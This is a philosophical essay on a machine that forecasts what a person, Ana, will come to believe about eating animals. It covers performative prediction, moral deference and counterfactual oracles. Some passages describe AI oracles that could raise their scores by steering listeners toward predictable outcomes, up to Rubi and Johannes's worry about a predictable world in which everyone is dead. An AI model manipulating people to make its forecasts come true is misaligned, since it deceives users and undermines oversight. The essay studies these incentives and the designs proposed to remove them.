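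Even a machine that announced only fixed points, meaning forecasts that stay accurate after people hear them, would score better on some than on others. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The quadratic score rates 10 and 90 equally and 60 lower, although the difference between 10 and 90 matters a great deal to the bank's customers. The machine would score even better by announcing that a run was certain, which would raise the real chance to about 95 per cent. Rubi and Johannes worry about far more powerful oracles, because the most predictable world might be one in which everyone is dead.

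Machine-learning researchers call such effects "performative prediction", a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to philosophy, where "performative utterances" such as "I promise" carry out an act by being said. It describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and release it, and its predictions then change the people or things it predicts. If the developers keep refitting the model to the latest results without allowing for the effect of the next release, the forecasts may settle at a fixed point. The corrections that took Ana from 0.7 to 0.54 and on towards 0.3 follow this pattern.

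Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be a safer way to build a predictor, because the machine isn't choosing among fixed points to improve its score. But the fixed point it reaches can still depend on its first forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast a little above 60 per cent would rise towards 90 after repeated refitting, and one a little below would fall towards 10.

A prediction in a sealed envelope affects nobody, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that predictions about people are always performative. But the paper also describes what researchers call performative power, which should worry Ana. A firm with enough of it can use predictions to steer people towards whatever is most profitable. If the company that sells plant-based sausages owned Ana's machine, and several forecasts would each come true if she heard them, the company could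 pick the one that sold the most sausages.

Two proposed remedies are to have the machine predict as if nobody would hear it and to make several machines compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more predictors compete so that one can gain only what the others lose, none of them benefits from influencing what the listener does. A predictor that made the listener more predictable would help its rivals as much as itself. The method also worked in a simple computer experiment. It would remove the machines' incentive to influence Ana, but if two rival machines both announced 0.9 and she believed them without reservation, both would still be right.

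Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting what will follow each possible reaction to the forecast. In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. There are few cases with distancing and many without it, so no single probability can be accurate. But a forecast that gives the outcome both with and without distancing is accurate whatever the officials decide. Ordinary proper scoring rules may still fail to reward a correct forecast of this kind, so Boeken and colleagues devise new ones.

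The machine could similarly tell Ana what she will believe if she reads about farming and if she doesn't. Boeken and colleagues' guarantee requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the reaction it lists. That is plausible for Covid, because a forecast can't affect the virus directly. But Ana's forecast is about her own belief. If she hears that reading about farming will convince her that eating animals is wrong, she may find the books more convincing because she expects to be convinced.

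## In what senses could relying on the machine defeat itself?

If a forecast changes how convincing Ana finds her books, it interferes with the thinking it was meant to predict. This is one reason to call reliance on the machine self-defeating, meaning that it undermines her purpose in using the machine. But the term covers several different complaints. The attempt to answer Ana's question might loop forever without anyone considering the animals. The machine might end the thinking that makes its forecasts worth hearing. It might leave her with worse beliefs than she would have had otherwise, or forecast that she will stop trusting it.

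How serious these complaints are depends on how much she relies on the machine. She could treat a forecast as one piece of evidence, as she did when it raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.59. Or she could defer completely to the machine's judgement, treating it as what Elga calls a guru.

### A test that never reaches the animals

Suppose Ana's only test of whether an act is wrong is whether she would conclude that it is after enough thought. To decide whether eating animals is wrong, she asks what she would conclude. But after enough thought she would still have only this test, so she would have to ask the same question again, and so on. She may know how pigs live, how they die and whether they are afraid, but she never uses this knowledge, because the test is only about her own conclusions.

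Stopping the thinking after ten years doesn't avoid the circle that Wei Dai pointed out. Ana at the end of those years could only ask what she was about to conclude, and any conclusion she reached would be correct by her test, much as any forecast comes true for a person who believes whatever the machine announces. The test would give her no reason to choose one conclusion over another, and she could pass it without examining the ethical question at all.

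Some version of Ana has to decide without relying on a forecast, by thinking about what happens to the pig, just as Bob's laboratory tests the water and not his opinion of it. Her brother, who has no patience for reading, can then ask what she would conclude, and so can Ana today. Because of the regress, nobody can rely on the test alone, but people outside the reasoning it reports can still use it as a tool. An unheard forecast keeps Ana outside that reasoning, at least about eating animals, because it describes a life in which nobody told her the answer.

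A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, worried that he could not check his moral conclusions the way he could check a multiplication by counting pebbles. This problem is separate from the regress, and Ana would have it even without the machine.

### Skipping the ten years

Ana is interested in her older self's opinion because she expects to read, visit a farm and argue with her brother before she forms it. If she learns today what that opinion will be, she may not bother to do those things.

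If hearing an actual forecast makes Ana give up reading, the forecast will still be correct, but the opinion it reports will be based on no more thought about animals than she has already given them. An unheard forecast reports the opinion she would reach by doing the reading without hearing the forecast, and that opinion is no worse if she does hear it and stops reading.

Consulting the machine once may do Ana little harm, particularly if it predicts what she would believe without hearing its answer. A lifelong habit is different. Suppose that since she was eighteen she has asked the machine every moral question, such as whether to lie to a friend or report a colleague, and has never worked through one herself. When she now asks about eating animals, the machine can predict what she would believe if it gave her no answer this once, but she would be forming that belief with no practice in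 moral reasoning.

The forecasts might become less informative over time, as some invented figures show. Suppose a user's unprompted opinions have a 0.7 chance of being true when she is eighteen, 0.6 at twenty-eight, and 0.5 at thirty-eight. If the machine always predicts those opinions correctly and she starts each question with a credence of 0.5, its forecasts would justify credences of 0.7, 0.6, and finally 0.5, at which point they give her no reason to change her mind. She could not detect this decline from the machine's record, because its predictions of her opinions would all have been correct.

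Ana might also count the same opinion more than once. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, a chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), Elga points out that a further opinion should move a person only to the extent that it is independent of those she has already taken into account. He imagines a group of advisers who always end up agreeing with one another. The first to disagree with you gives you new evidence, but a second adds none, because you already knew he would agree with the first. If Ana adopts the forecast belief now and consults the machine again next year, it may well give the same forecast partly because she already holds the belief, so she would be wrong to take that as confirmation.

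She would also find it hard to know when to revise the belief. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar danger for consequentialists, who think the one ultimate moral aim is to make outcomes as good as possible. They might calculate that outcomes would be better if everyone believed a different morality, arrange to believe it, and forget that they had done so. If the world later changed and the new morality began to make a nuclear war more likely, nobody would think of revising it, because they wouldn't remember adopting it for its results. Parfit suggests that a few people should keep the old belief and the evidence of what happened.

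Suppose Ana comes to believe that eating animals is wrong because the machine forecast it, and five years later supermarkets start selling pork grown from a few cells without killing a pig. If the reading she skipped would have persuaded her that the killing was wrong, she has no objection to this pork. If it would have persuaded her that animals are not the sort of thing to eat at all, she might object. She can't tell which, because the forecast came without reasons. As a precaution like Parfit's, she could keep thinking about some questions herself, including a few that the machine has already answered.

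### Failing by its own aims

Parfit asked when a theory fails in its own terms. His main example is the theory that it is rational for each person to do whatever would be best for himself. He calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him would make him achieve them less well on the whole. It is *directly* self-defeating if successfully doing what it requires would certainly make him achieve them less well.

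Parfit illustrates the indirect kind of self-defeat with Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works until she collapses from exhaustion, and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she could bring herself to do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her. So if happiness is what is good for her, she is better off being someone who sometimes acts against her own interests. Parfit denies that this counts against the self-interest theory, because the theory implies that she should stay as she is rather than become someone who never acts against her interests. He compares the theory to a doctor who recommends a healthier climate and is not to blame if the patient refuses to move and dies.

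Parfit also imagines that Satan ensures that believing the best moral theory has bad effects by that theory's own standards. People would be better off not believing it, but it would still be the best theory. An idealising subjectivist can defend his view in the same way. Suppose that everyone who accepts his view buys a machine, gives up reflecting, and ends up further than ever from what they would believe after ideal reflection. He could regret this without concluding that his view was false. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disagrees with Parfit, holding that indirect self-defeat can count against a moral theory.

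Even if Parfit is right about theories, Ana can't defend her reliance on the machine in the same way. "Believe what the machine forecasts" is a method for finding out what is right, and the only reason to use a method is its results. A theory of nutrition could be true even if worrying about it made people ill, but a diet that makes people ill is a bad diet. If Ana followed the method perfectly and ended up with more false beliefs than she would otherwise have had, it would fail directly. If the extra false beliefs came from lazy habits she picked up by using it, it would fail indirectly, and she would still have a reason to stop.

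Whether relying on the machine defeats itself depends on how well the person would do without it. Someone whose moral judgement is no better than chance, but who can expect to be wiser in ten years, might do better with the machine.

But something that is better for each person may be worse for everyone if they all do it. Parfit gives the example of fishermen in an overfished sea. Each does better by trying to catch more, whatever the others do, but if they all try, each does worse than if none had. Moral inquiry might work the same way, because Ana learns from books and arguments that other people produce by thinking for themselves. The table gives made-up probabilities that she ends up with a true belief about eating animals.

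| | Others think for themselves | Others consult their machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks for herself | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Ana consults the machine | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Whatever the others do, consulting the machine raises Ana's chance of a true belief by 0.05. The same is true for everyone else, so if they all do what is better for themselves, each has a 0.55 chance of a true belief instead of the 0.65 they could have had. The machines would still predict people's opinions correctly, but those people would have had very little to read. Parfit's term for this is directly *collectively* self-defeating. Ana couldn't prevent it by thinking harder, because the outcome depends on what everyone else does.

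### A forecast that she will stop trusting it

Suppose the machine forecasts that in ten years Ana will believe its forecasts are no guide to ethics. If her rule is to believe whatever it forecasts she will believe, she should believe this now and ignore its forecasts, including the one about eating animals. But she accepted this belief only because the machine forecast it. If its forecasts are no guide, she loses her reason for the belief, and so her reason to stop using the machine.

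Elga's chapter raises a similar difficulty for what he calls conciliatory views, on which a person who learns that a respected friend disagrees with her should move at least a little towards the friend's opinion. If the friend rejects conciliatory views themselves, her view requires her to start giving it up. To show what is wrong with this, Elga imagines that *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that rates appliances, tells readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow both pieces of advice. He concludes that a fundamental policy must treat itself as correct to be consistent. If a reader complained that *Consumer Reports* always ranked itself first among consumer magazines, the editors could fairly reply that consistency with their product ratings required it. Likewise, a person can consistently move towards her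 friends' opinions about the weather and much else, but not about how to respond to disagreement.

By the same reasoning, Ana could trust the machine about everything except itself. Unlike the magazine, the machine doesn't contradict itself, because it gives no advice. It may correctly predict that in ten years she will think both that eating animals is wrong and that the machine is no guide. Her rule of adopting every belief it forecasts is inconsistent, but an exception for beliefs about the machine would fix that.

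Philosophers disagree about whether such an exception is justified or merely convenient. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that it is arbitrary. He rejects Elga's defence and one by Pittard, who thinks that the reason for deferring to others in ordinary disagreements doesn't apply to disagreements about disagreement. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that conciliatory views will never stop undermining themselves and that people should abandon them. Weintraub rejects several proposed answers but defends one.

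The exception would also have a practical drawback. After ten years with the machine, Ana's older self should know a good deal about whether it is worth consulting, yet this is the only subject on which Ana would ignore her. It is also unclear how far the exception extends. A forecast that Ana will come to think most people get their moral opinions from their friends isn't about the machine, but it would give her a reason to trust all the machine's forecasts about ethics less.

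Ana needs an exception only if believing the machine is her fundamental policy. A patient can take her doctor's advice to see a different doctor without contradicting herself, because she trusts the first one for some other reason, such as his training. If Ana treats forecasts as evidence, her trust in them likewise depends on her view of her older self, and a forecast that she will lose faith in the machine gives her more evidence about that older self.

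Suppose, as before, that she thinks her older self's reliability is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, and that a machine that never errs has raised her confidence in an ethical claim from 0.5 to 0.6. Then she hears that her older self will think such forecasts are no better than a coin toss. Assume that her older self is as reliable about this as about ethics. If the right figure is 0.7, this later belief is mistaken, and her older self had a 0.3 chance of holding it. If the right figure is 0.5, the belief is correct, and her older self had a 0.5 chance of holding it. The probability that the right figure is 0.5 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.625. Her average estimate of the reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.375 × 0.7 + 0.625 × 0.5, or 0.575.

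So her credence that eating animals is wrong falls from 0.6 to 0.575. She trusts the machine slightly less, and the circle does not start.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper argued, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will only discover later. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full and give the grounds for it would already have made it. He claimed in particular that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results. If Ana is going to change her mind because of an argument nobody has thought of yet, his argument might seem to show that the machine can't forecast the change.

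The machine could still forecast Ana's conclusion. People often predict that a friend will leave his job without knowing what will persuade him, and a machine might predict from Ana's temperament that she will turn against eating animals. She already understands the claim that eating animals is wrong, so the forecast need not contain anything new to her.

Beliefs that depend on new ideas are harder to predict, because a full prediction would reveal the ideas early. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for prejudice against other species. A machine consulted in 1960 might have predicted that one of his future readers would stop eating meat. But it could not have described everything she would believe without explaining speciesism, which would have made the idea available ten years early.

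A machine that simulates Ana's reasoning brings ideas forward in this way. It works through the books she will read, the doubts she will have and the arguments she will think of, so when it predicts her belief it already contains her later reasons. Popper's claim is about what people will know *only* tomorrow. These reasons exist today, even if no one has read them, so his claim doesn't rule out such a machine, nor would the machine be a counterexample to it. The simulation also weakens the complaint that Ana skips the inquiry, because the reasoning has been done, though not by her.

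Popper's point about a predictor's own results matters more if Ana consults the machine throughout the ten years. Her beliefs at the end will then depend on the forecasts she hears along the way, so the machine has to work out all of those forecasts before it can give her this one. That might be possible for three or four consultations. But if she takes every moral question to the machine, and the people whose books she reads do the same, then it mostly has to predict its own forecasts.

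None of these difficulties rules out every use of the machine. The regress arises only if Ana has no other test of wrongness, and the circle of distrust arises only if she believes every forecast. She avoids both if she asks once about eating animals, treats the answer as evidence and keeps reading. The replacement problem remains, because even one forecast can tempt her to stop reading. However careful she is, the books will also get worse if the people who might have written them ask their machines instead.

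## Can a person take up a moral belief because they are forecast to hold it?

Suppose Ana uses the machine as carefully as anyone could. Her brother asks whether she thinks it is wrong to eat animals, and she says, "I'm going to think so." He will probably reply that he asked what she thinks now. Her prediction is true, and she may have good reason to rely on it, but it is a strange way to answer him.

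### Thinking about the pigs

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans noticed that people seldom look inside themselves to find out what they believe. If you ask a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he thinks about governments and weapons, just as he would if you had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because he looks through the question about his mind to the question about the world. Likewise, Ana would normally answer her brother by thinking about pigs.

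In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes two stances a person can take towards her own beliefs. In the deliberative stance, she says what she believes by making up her mind about the subject. In the theoretical stance, she finds out what she believes as an observer would, from evidence about herself. In one of Moran's examples, such evidence convinces a patient in psychoanalysis that she believes someone close to her betrayed her. But when she asks herself whether he did, she finds no reason to think so. She knows she believes he betrayed her, but she can't sincerely assert that he did.

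The machine could put Ana in the patient's position by reporting that she is already more convinced than she admits. She would learn something about herself, but she would not get an argument about pigs.

In "Doxastic Deliberation" (2005), Nishi Shah and David Velleman applied transparency to the question of what to believe. They argue that when a person asks herself whether to believe something, that question gives way to the question whether it is true. This happens, they say, because a belief is correct only if it is true, and anyone who thinks of her attitude as a belief accepts this standard. So Ana can't settle whether to believe that eating animals is wrong by reasoning that she will come to believe it eventually and may as well start now to avoid ten years of indecision. That convenience might be a reason to have a hypnotist give her the belief, but it has no bearing on whether eating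 animals is wrong.

Transparency doesn't rule out using the forecast. If Ana's older self is a good enough judge, the forecast also bears on the question about the world, just as a barometer helps someone who wonders whether it will rain, even if they don't look at the sky. She could have given her brother a better answer: "I'm going to think so, and I expect to have thought about it properly by then, so it probably is."

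### Knowing how the deliberation ends

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958) that nobody can be certain what he will decide while he is still deciding. A man wondering whether to resign might weigh the reasons and become certain that he will, but then he has made his decision. Or he might become certain that he won't because he has always lost his nerve before. In that case he has stopped deciding and is treating his staying as something that will happen to him rather than as up to him.

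Moran uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop to show what is wrong with the second kind of certainty. At the table, the gambler relies on his resolution to stop him, as if it were simply a fact about him, but discovers that it will stop him only if he keeps to it. Even if he had good evidence that he won't gamble, he would still have to decide whether to.

Even if the argument also applies to beliefs, a forecast from a machine that never errs would not end Ana's deliberation. She is deciding what to believe today, and the forecast is about what she will believe in ten years. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't." But it would not be absurd for Ana to say "In ten years I will believe that eating animals is wrong, but it isn't," so she can be certain of her later belief and still have to decide whether to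 hold it now.

Suppose the machine predicted the conclusion Ana would reach about pigs tonight. She could still think the question through, just as a schoolboy who has looked up the answer at the back of the book can still do the sum and learn why the answer is right. She might find it hard, though, to consider the opposing arguments fairly. She would also still have to find out whether her predicted conclusion was right, whereas the schoolboy already has the right answer.

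Hampshire and Hart's argument doesn't rule out using the forecast, but it does show that using it is a different activity from deliberating about animals. When Ana relies on the forecast, she thinks about herself and how good a judge she will be. She can also think about pigs that same evening, but thinking about her future judgment isn't a way of thinking about them. This doesn't make it wrong for her to rely on the forecast, just as it isn't wrong for a sailor to read a barometer instead of studying the clouds.

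### Why moral deference seems odd

Many philosophers think worse of people who form their moral beliefs as the sailor forms his beliefs about storms. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He sees nothing wrong with depending on the map app, but thinks something is wrong with depending on the moral app, even if everyone knows it is reliable.

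Howell's worry applies to Ana, because on his account a person can also defer to herself at another time. He imagines having amnesia and discovering that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. In that case, he should probably take his own word for it. But if he had forgotten his values and discovered that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it would seem problematic to adopt that belief again on that basis.

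Howell uses such cases to argue that doubts about the adviser's reliability can't explain the unease. If the adviser is oneself, he says, any reason to doubt the adviser's competence is a reason to doubt one's own. That doesn't follow for Ana, who may be thinking clearly today but in ten years be exhausted or paid by the sausage company. Still, Howell could reply, probably correctly, that the unease would remain even if she had no such doubts.

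Sarah McGrath wrote about the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Deference is *pure* when a person relies on somebody else for the moral judgement itself, rather than for facts such as whether fish feel pain. McGrath later presented the oddness of pure deference as a difficulty for moral realists. If there are deep and unobvious facts about ethics, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

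Sliwa (2012) points out in *In defense of moral testimony* that the puzzle about moral testimony isn't only a problem for realists. The crudest expressivists, who treat moral condemnation as something like booing, can solve it easily because it would be silly to boo something on a friend's recommendation, but they can't account for moral disagreement. Allan Gibbard, a more sophisticated expressivist, explicitly allows that someone else finding a norm credible can be a reason to accept it.

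*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers realists and others a simpler explanation. An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you are to answer a question, and deferring to one would be suspicious in any subject. This may explain what seems wrong with Eleanor taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. It wouldn't explain what seems wrong in Ana's case if her older self will have read many books that she hasn't.

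### Bullies, a doubtful Monet and a calm colleague

Sliwa denies that there is a general problem with taking moral advice, which people do all the time. In one of her cases, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows that she is inclined to excuse her friends, so she asks someone else. If she thought harder about it herself, the same bias might affect her again. The person she asks may also be better at recognising bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Ana's machine could help Susan in much the same way by giving her an idealised forecast of what she would think if the pranksters were strangers.

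Eleanor's case troubles Sliwa because the question is controversial. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about meat, so Eleanor would have ended up with the opposite belief if she had happened to ask a different friend. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a painting that may or may not be a Monet. If distinguished experts have argued about it for years, the owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. Ana faces the same difficulty. She is consulting one person on a question that divides philosophers almost evenly, and the fact that this person is her future self gives her no special assurance that the person is right. But on Sliwa's account the difficulty isn't specific to ethics, and Ana would face it equally if she asked the machine what she was going to think about the painting.

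David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If a moral expert is more likely to be right than you are, he thinks deferring to her is sometimes permissible, even admirable, and sometimes required.

In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz describes one of Enoch's examples. Emotion easily sways Enoch's judgement about military action, and he has a colleague who is more careful. They have often disagreed about an operation at first, and Enoch has later come to agree with the colleague. The next time they disagree, he has reason to trust the colleague's judgement over his own.

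The colleague's opinion is in effect a forecast of what Enoch himself will think once he has calmed down, so this case is about as close as the debate comes to Ana's machine. It also shares a weakness with Ana's review of her own past, because Enoch's evidence that the colleague is right is that he ended up agreeing. The law student who joined the tobacco company could say the same of the senior partner who persuaded him.

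Enoch's duty concerns what people do. Howell separates deferring in action from deferring in belief, and says that he might wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming any belief about which looks best. At dinner, Ana can minimise her risk of acting wrongly by ordering beans, whatever the machine forecasts, since hardly anyone thinks eating beans is wrong. The forecast matters more if each option might be wrong. She might wonder whether to go on feeding her old cat meat, which costs other animals their lives, or to change its diet and perhaps make it ill. If her own judgement on such questions is right 60 per cent of the time and her older self's is right 70 per cent, she would go wrong in 30 per cent of cases instead of 40 by acting on forecasts. That is a serious reason to act on them, but she could do so without any settled belief about the cat.

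### What the forecast leaves out

Hills thinks that a person who takes someone's word on a moral matter may gain knowledge but still lacks moral understanding, a grasp of *why* the claim is true. Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating animals is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

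Ana has none of these abilities if the forecast is all she has to go on. That is why she couldn't tell whether to object to pork grown without killing a pig. If her niece asks whether giving up meat also means giving up prawns, Ana won't be able to answer until she is forty-five.

Her older self may understand the matter perfectly, but the machine reports only her conclusion. If Ana learned that she would speak fluent Portuguese in ten years, she still couldn't order a coffee in Lisbon. (Hearing her older self's arguments would be another matter.)

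Hills connects understanding with how much credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that both Hills and McGrath argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Howell thinks a simple version of this complaint rests on a mistake. A girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, rather than because the priest said so. Similarly, Ana can refuse pork because eating it is wrong, without thinking about the machine. This answers the simple version but not Hills, who wants people to respond to whatever *makes* the act wrong. If the pig's fear is what makes eating pork wrong, Ana is right to refuse it, but the pig's fear is not among her reasons.

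Hills argues that somebody else's opinion is at best a worthless basis for a moral belief, because people need to base the belief on the reasons anyway, and at worst a harmful one, because it might stop them from doing so. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, grants that testimony gives at most knowledge rather than understanding, but denies that this makes it bad or that people would understand more if they disregarded it. That seems right about Ana, who doesn't understand the matter now and would understand it no better if she ignored the forecast. Hearing the forecast harms her only if it stops her from reading about the matter.

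Fritz finds a further gap in Hills's argument. A person who learns that somebody disagrees with her might hold her belief less confidently, give it up and suspend judgement, or switch to the other person's belief and hold it because he does. Only someone who switches is deferring. A requirement to base moral beliefs on the right reasons counts against switching, but has no obvious bearing on a person who only becomes less sure. When the forecast moves Ana's credence from 0.4 to 0.59, she is less sure than she was. On Fritz's account she hasn't deferred, because she hasn't yet adopted a belief that needs a basis. If the machine and her older self were so reliable that she went to 0.95, it would be hard to deny that she believed eating animals was wrong, and that she believed it because of the forecast.

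Some philosophers doubt that Hills has described what matters. Sliwa later argued in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is simply the ability to tell right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Spending an afternoon in a pig shed might improve Ana's ability to tell right from wrong more than any explanation she could repeat to her niece.

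Howell uses two characters to challenge Hills. Sam has written one excellent dissertation in favour of utilitarianism and another against it. He can explain what either theory implies about any case, and he asks the app which theory is true. Once it answers, he understands his moral beliefs as well as anyone could, yet something still seems to be wrong with him. Ursula can't explain her moral views and has trouble following other people's explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell admires her and concludes that Sam's problem is his character. He describes virtues as dispositions to act, feel and believe in certain ways, and a belief held by deference is largely disconnected from how the person acts and feels. Ana would believe that eating animals was wrong while the smell of bacon still made her hungry and the sight of a livestock lorry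 didn't move her. In ten years the belief may well fit her feelings and habits, but she would be taking it up before they had changed.

### Whether it helps that the adviser is Ana

People often object that moral deference makes a person depend on someone else for something she should supply herself. Ana might think this objection doesn't apply to her, since the belief she borrows will be her own.

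The objection that deference undermines autonomy or authenticity may be too weak to need an answer. Howell points out that a person can freely choose to defer and is then free to act rightly or wrongly on what she has learned. Everyone's thinking depends on outside influences, so if dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. Fritz also doubts that philosophers can define autonomy or authenticity so that it is both valuable and incompatible with deference. Suppose whatever your pastor tells you immediately seems true to you. Your beliefs are authentic in the sense that they match how things seem to you, but most people would find this at least as worrying as ordinary deference. A critic could reply that moral beliefs should express a person's true self, but would then have to explain what that is and why it matters.

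Howell distinguishes two ways of consulting a priest. You might share his values and ask him how they apply to a hard case, such as whether to lie to your parents when they ask if they were good parents. The priest then only adds up considerations that you already accept. Or you might ask him what to value in the first place, which Howell finds much more troubling. If a machine forecasts the moral beliefs Ana will hold when she is older, deferring to her older self could be like consulting the priest in either way. If her older self has acquired a reverence for life that Ana doesn't share and can't derive from anything she cares about, Ana would in effect be taking over a stranger's values, even though they belong to her future self.

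Relying on her own predicted opinion may in one respect be even worse for Ana than relying on a friend's advice. The friend has already done the thinking behind the advice, but Ana's older self hasn't, and only Ana can do it. If she treats her later opinion purely as a fact to look up, she resembles Sartre's gambler, who wanted his past resolution to keep him from gambling without his having to renew it.

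### Who stands behind the advice

The remaining objection is about the machine. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam asks the doctors to do everything they can, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. If he doesn't, his father will probably die, and the father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car.

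Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, so if the advice turns out to be bad, they can tell themselves that they weren't at fault. Adam can't, because any remorse he comes to feel will be for his own decision, whoever advised him. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a problem about compound interest doesn't. Adam may still ask for advice, but its weight depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound coming from someone who has faced such a decision can be banal on a tea towel. An adviser has moral authority because she can "stand behind" her words, and people judge whether she can by her life, her face and her voice. A machine has no life of the relevant kind, so Sparrow concludes that it can be neither wise nor foolish.

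Nikolaj Møller replies in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* that good judgement matters more than authority. Readers find wisdom in authors whose faces they never see, and a paralysed veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice can still give moral advice. These examples show that a moral adviser doesn't need a visible face or a natural voice, but the author and the veteran have both lived lives that lend weight to what they say. Møller's better example is Henry, a shy man with a stammer who has excellent judgement about Christian ethics but no authority in his community. His family sensibly follow his advice. However, they can tell how good his judgement is because they know him, so Sparrow could answer that Henry does have authority with the people who know him.

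In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) gives a version of Sparrow's story that is close to Ana's. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is in anguish, can't decide about his father and is running out of time. He has thought of tossing a coin. He realises that nobody knows him as well as Hal does, and lets it help him choose. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam deserves no criticism and remains responsible for the choice.

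The new story is more sympathetic, partly because Gogoshin holds that a true dilemma has no clear-cut right answer. Adam then needs a decision he can live with as his own, and a good prediction of himself may help him find one. But Gogoshin moves from Hal predicting what Adam would choose to Hal predicting what he *should* choose given his values, and these can differ if Adam tends to panic. Ana also thinks her question may have a right answer, and that she could get it wrong while being entirely true to character.

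Sparrow's objection applies less to Ana's machine than to Adam's app, because her machine gives no moral advice. Sparrow et al. (2025) hold in *The Testimony Gap* that a speaker gives testimony only if they stand behind their words. By that standard the forecast isn't testimony about ethics, and Ana can read it as she would a barometer, without needing it to be wise. The moral opinion it predicts is that of Ana at forty-five, a person with a face, a past and a capacity for remorse, who may be able to stand behind it. But Ana has to decide now, and she can't ask her older self what she meant.

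## Could the machine be asked a better question?

Ana can't question her older self, but she can ask the machine something other than what she will believe in ten years. She could ask what she would believe if nobody told her the answer, or which considerations would change her mind. She could have the machine run a thousand simulations of her thinking and count how often she reaches each view. Or she could describe in detail a way of reflecting and ask what view it would lead her to.

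### Scoring the machine only when nobody reads its answer

It is hard to train a machine to predict what Ana would believe if she never heard its prediction. Once she has heard it, developers can only observe what she believes afterward, and a machine scored on how well it predicts those beliefs may do best by making her more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way round this, which they call a counterfactual oracle. The machine produces an answer, and occasionally, at random, the system hides it from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. The rest of the time, the machine shuts down with a score of zero, and only then does anybody read the answer. Since the machine scores zero whatever its answer does to a reader, it can gain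 nothing by influencing one. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is

o = E(F given E)

where F is the quantity to predict, E is an erasure, and E(F given E) is the value of F to expect when nobody reads the answer.

In the earlier example, the machine scored better by announcing 0 than by announcing 0.3, Ana's true chance of coming to believe that eating animals is wrong. If the machine is scored only when she doesn't hear its answer, her chance in the scored cases stays at 0.3 whatever it announces. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 1², or 0.30, for announcing 0, and 0.21 for announcing 0.3. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where somebody reads the answer and one where nobody does. Only the second affects the reward.

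Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 25 down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6, with a published forecast of 6, therefore made 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on the unread forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the published ones did not, since it was predicting profits in a world without its forecasts. (The only published forecast that would have come true for that company is 10.5.)

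To do the same for moral beliefs, a developer could withhold the answer from one customer in a hundred and ask those customers ten years later what they believed. Ana would then be relying on the machine's record with other people. That record could be unreliable if customers who got no answer asked a rival's machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict how people will react to the second. Even customers who never ask again thought about the question enough to ask it once, so the machine learns about people who were refused an answer rather than people who never asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variant in which erasures happen only in the machine's model of the world. Nobody has to go without an answer, but the accuracy of the forecast then depends on the accuracy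 of the model.

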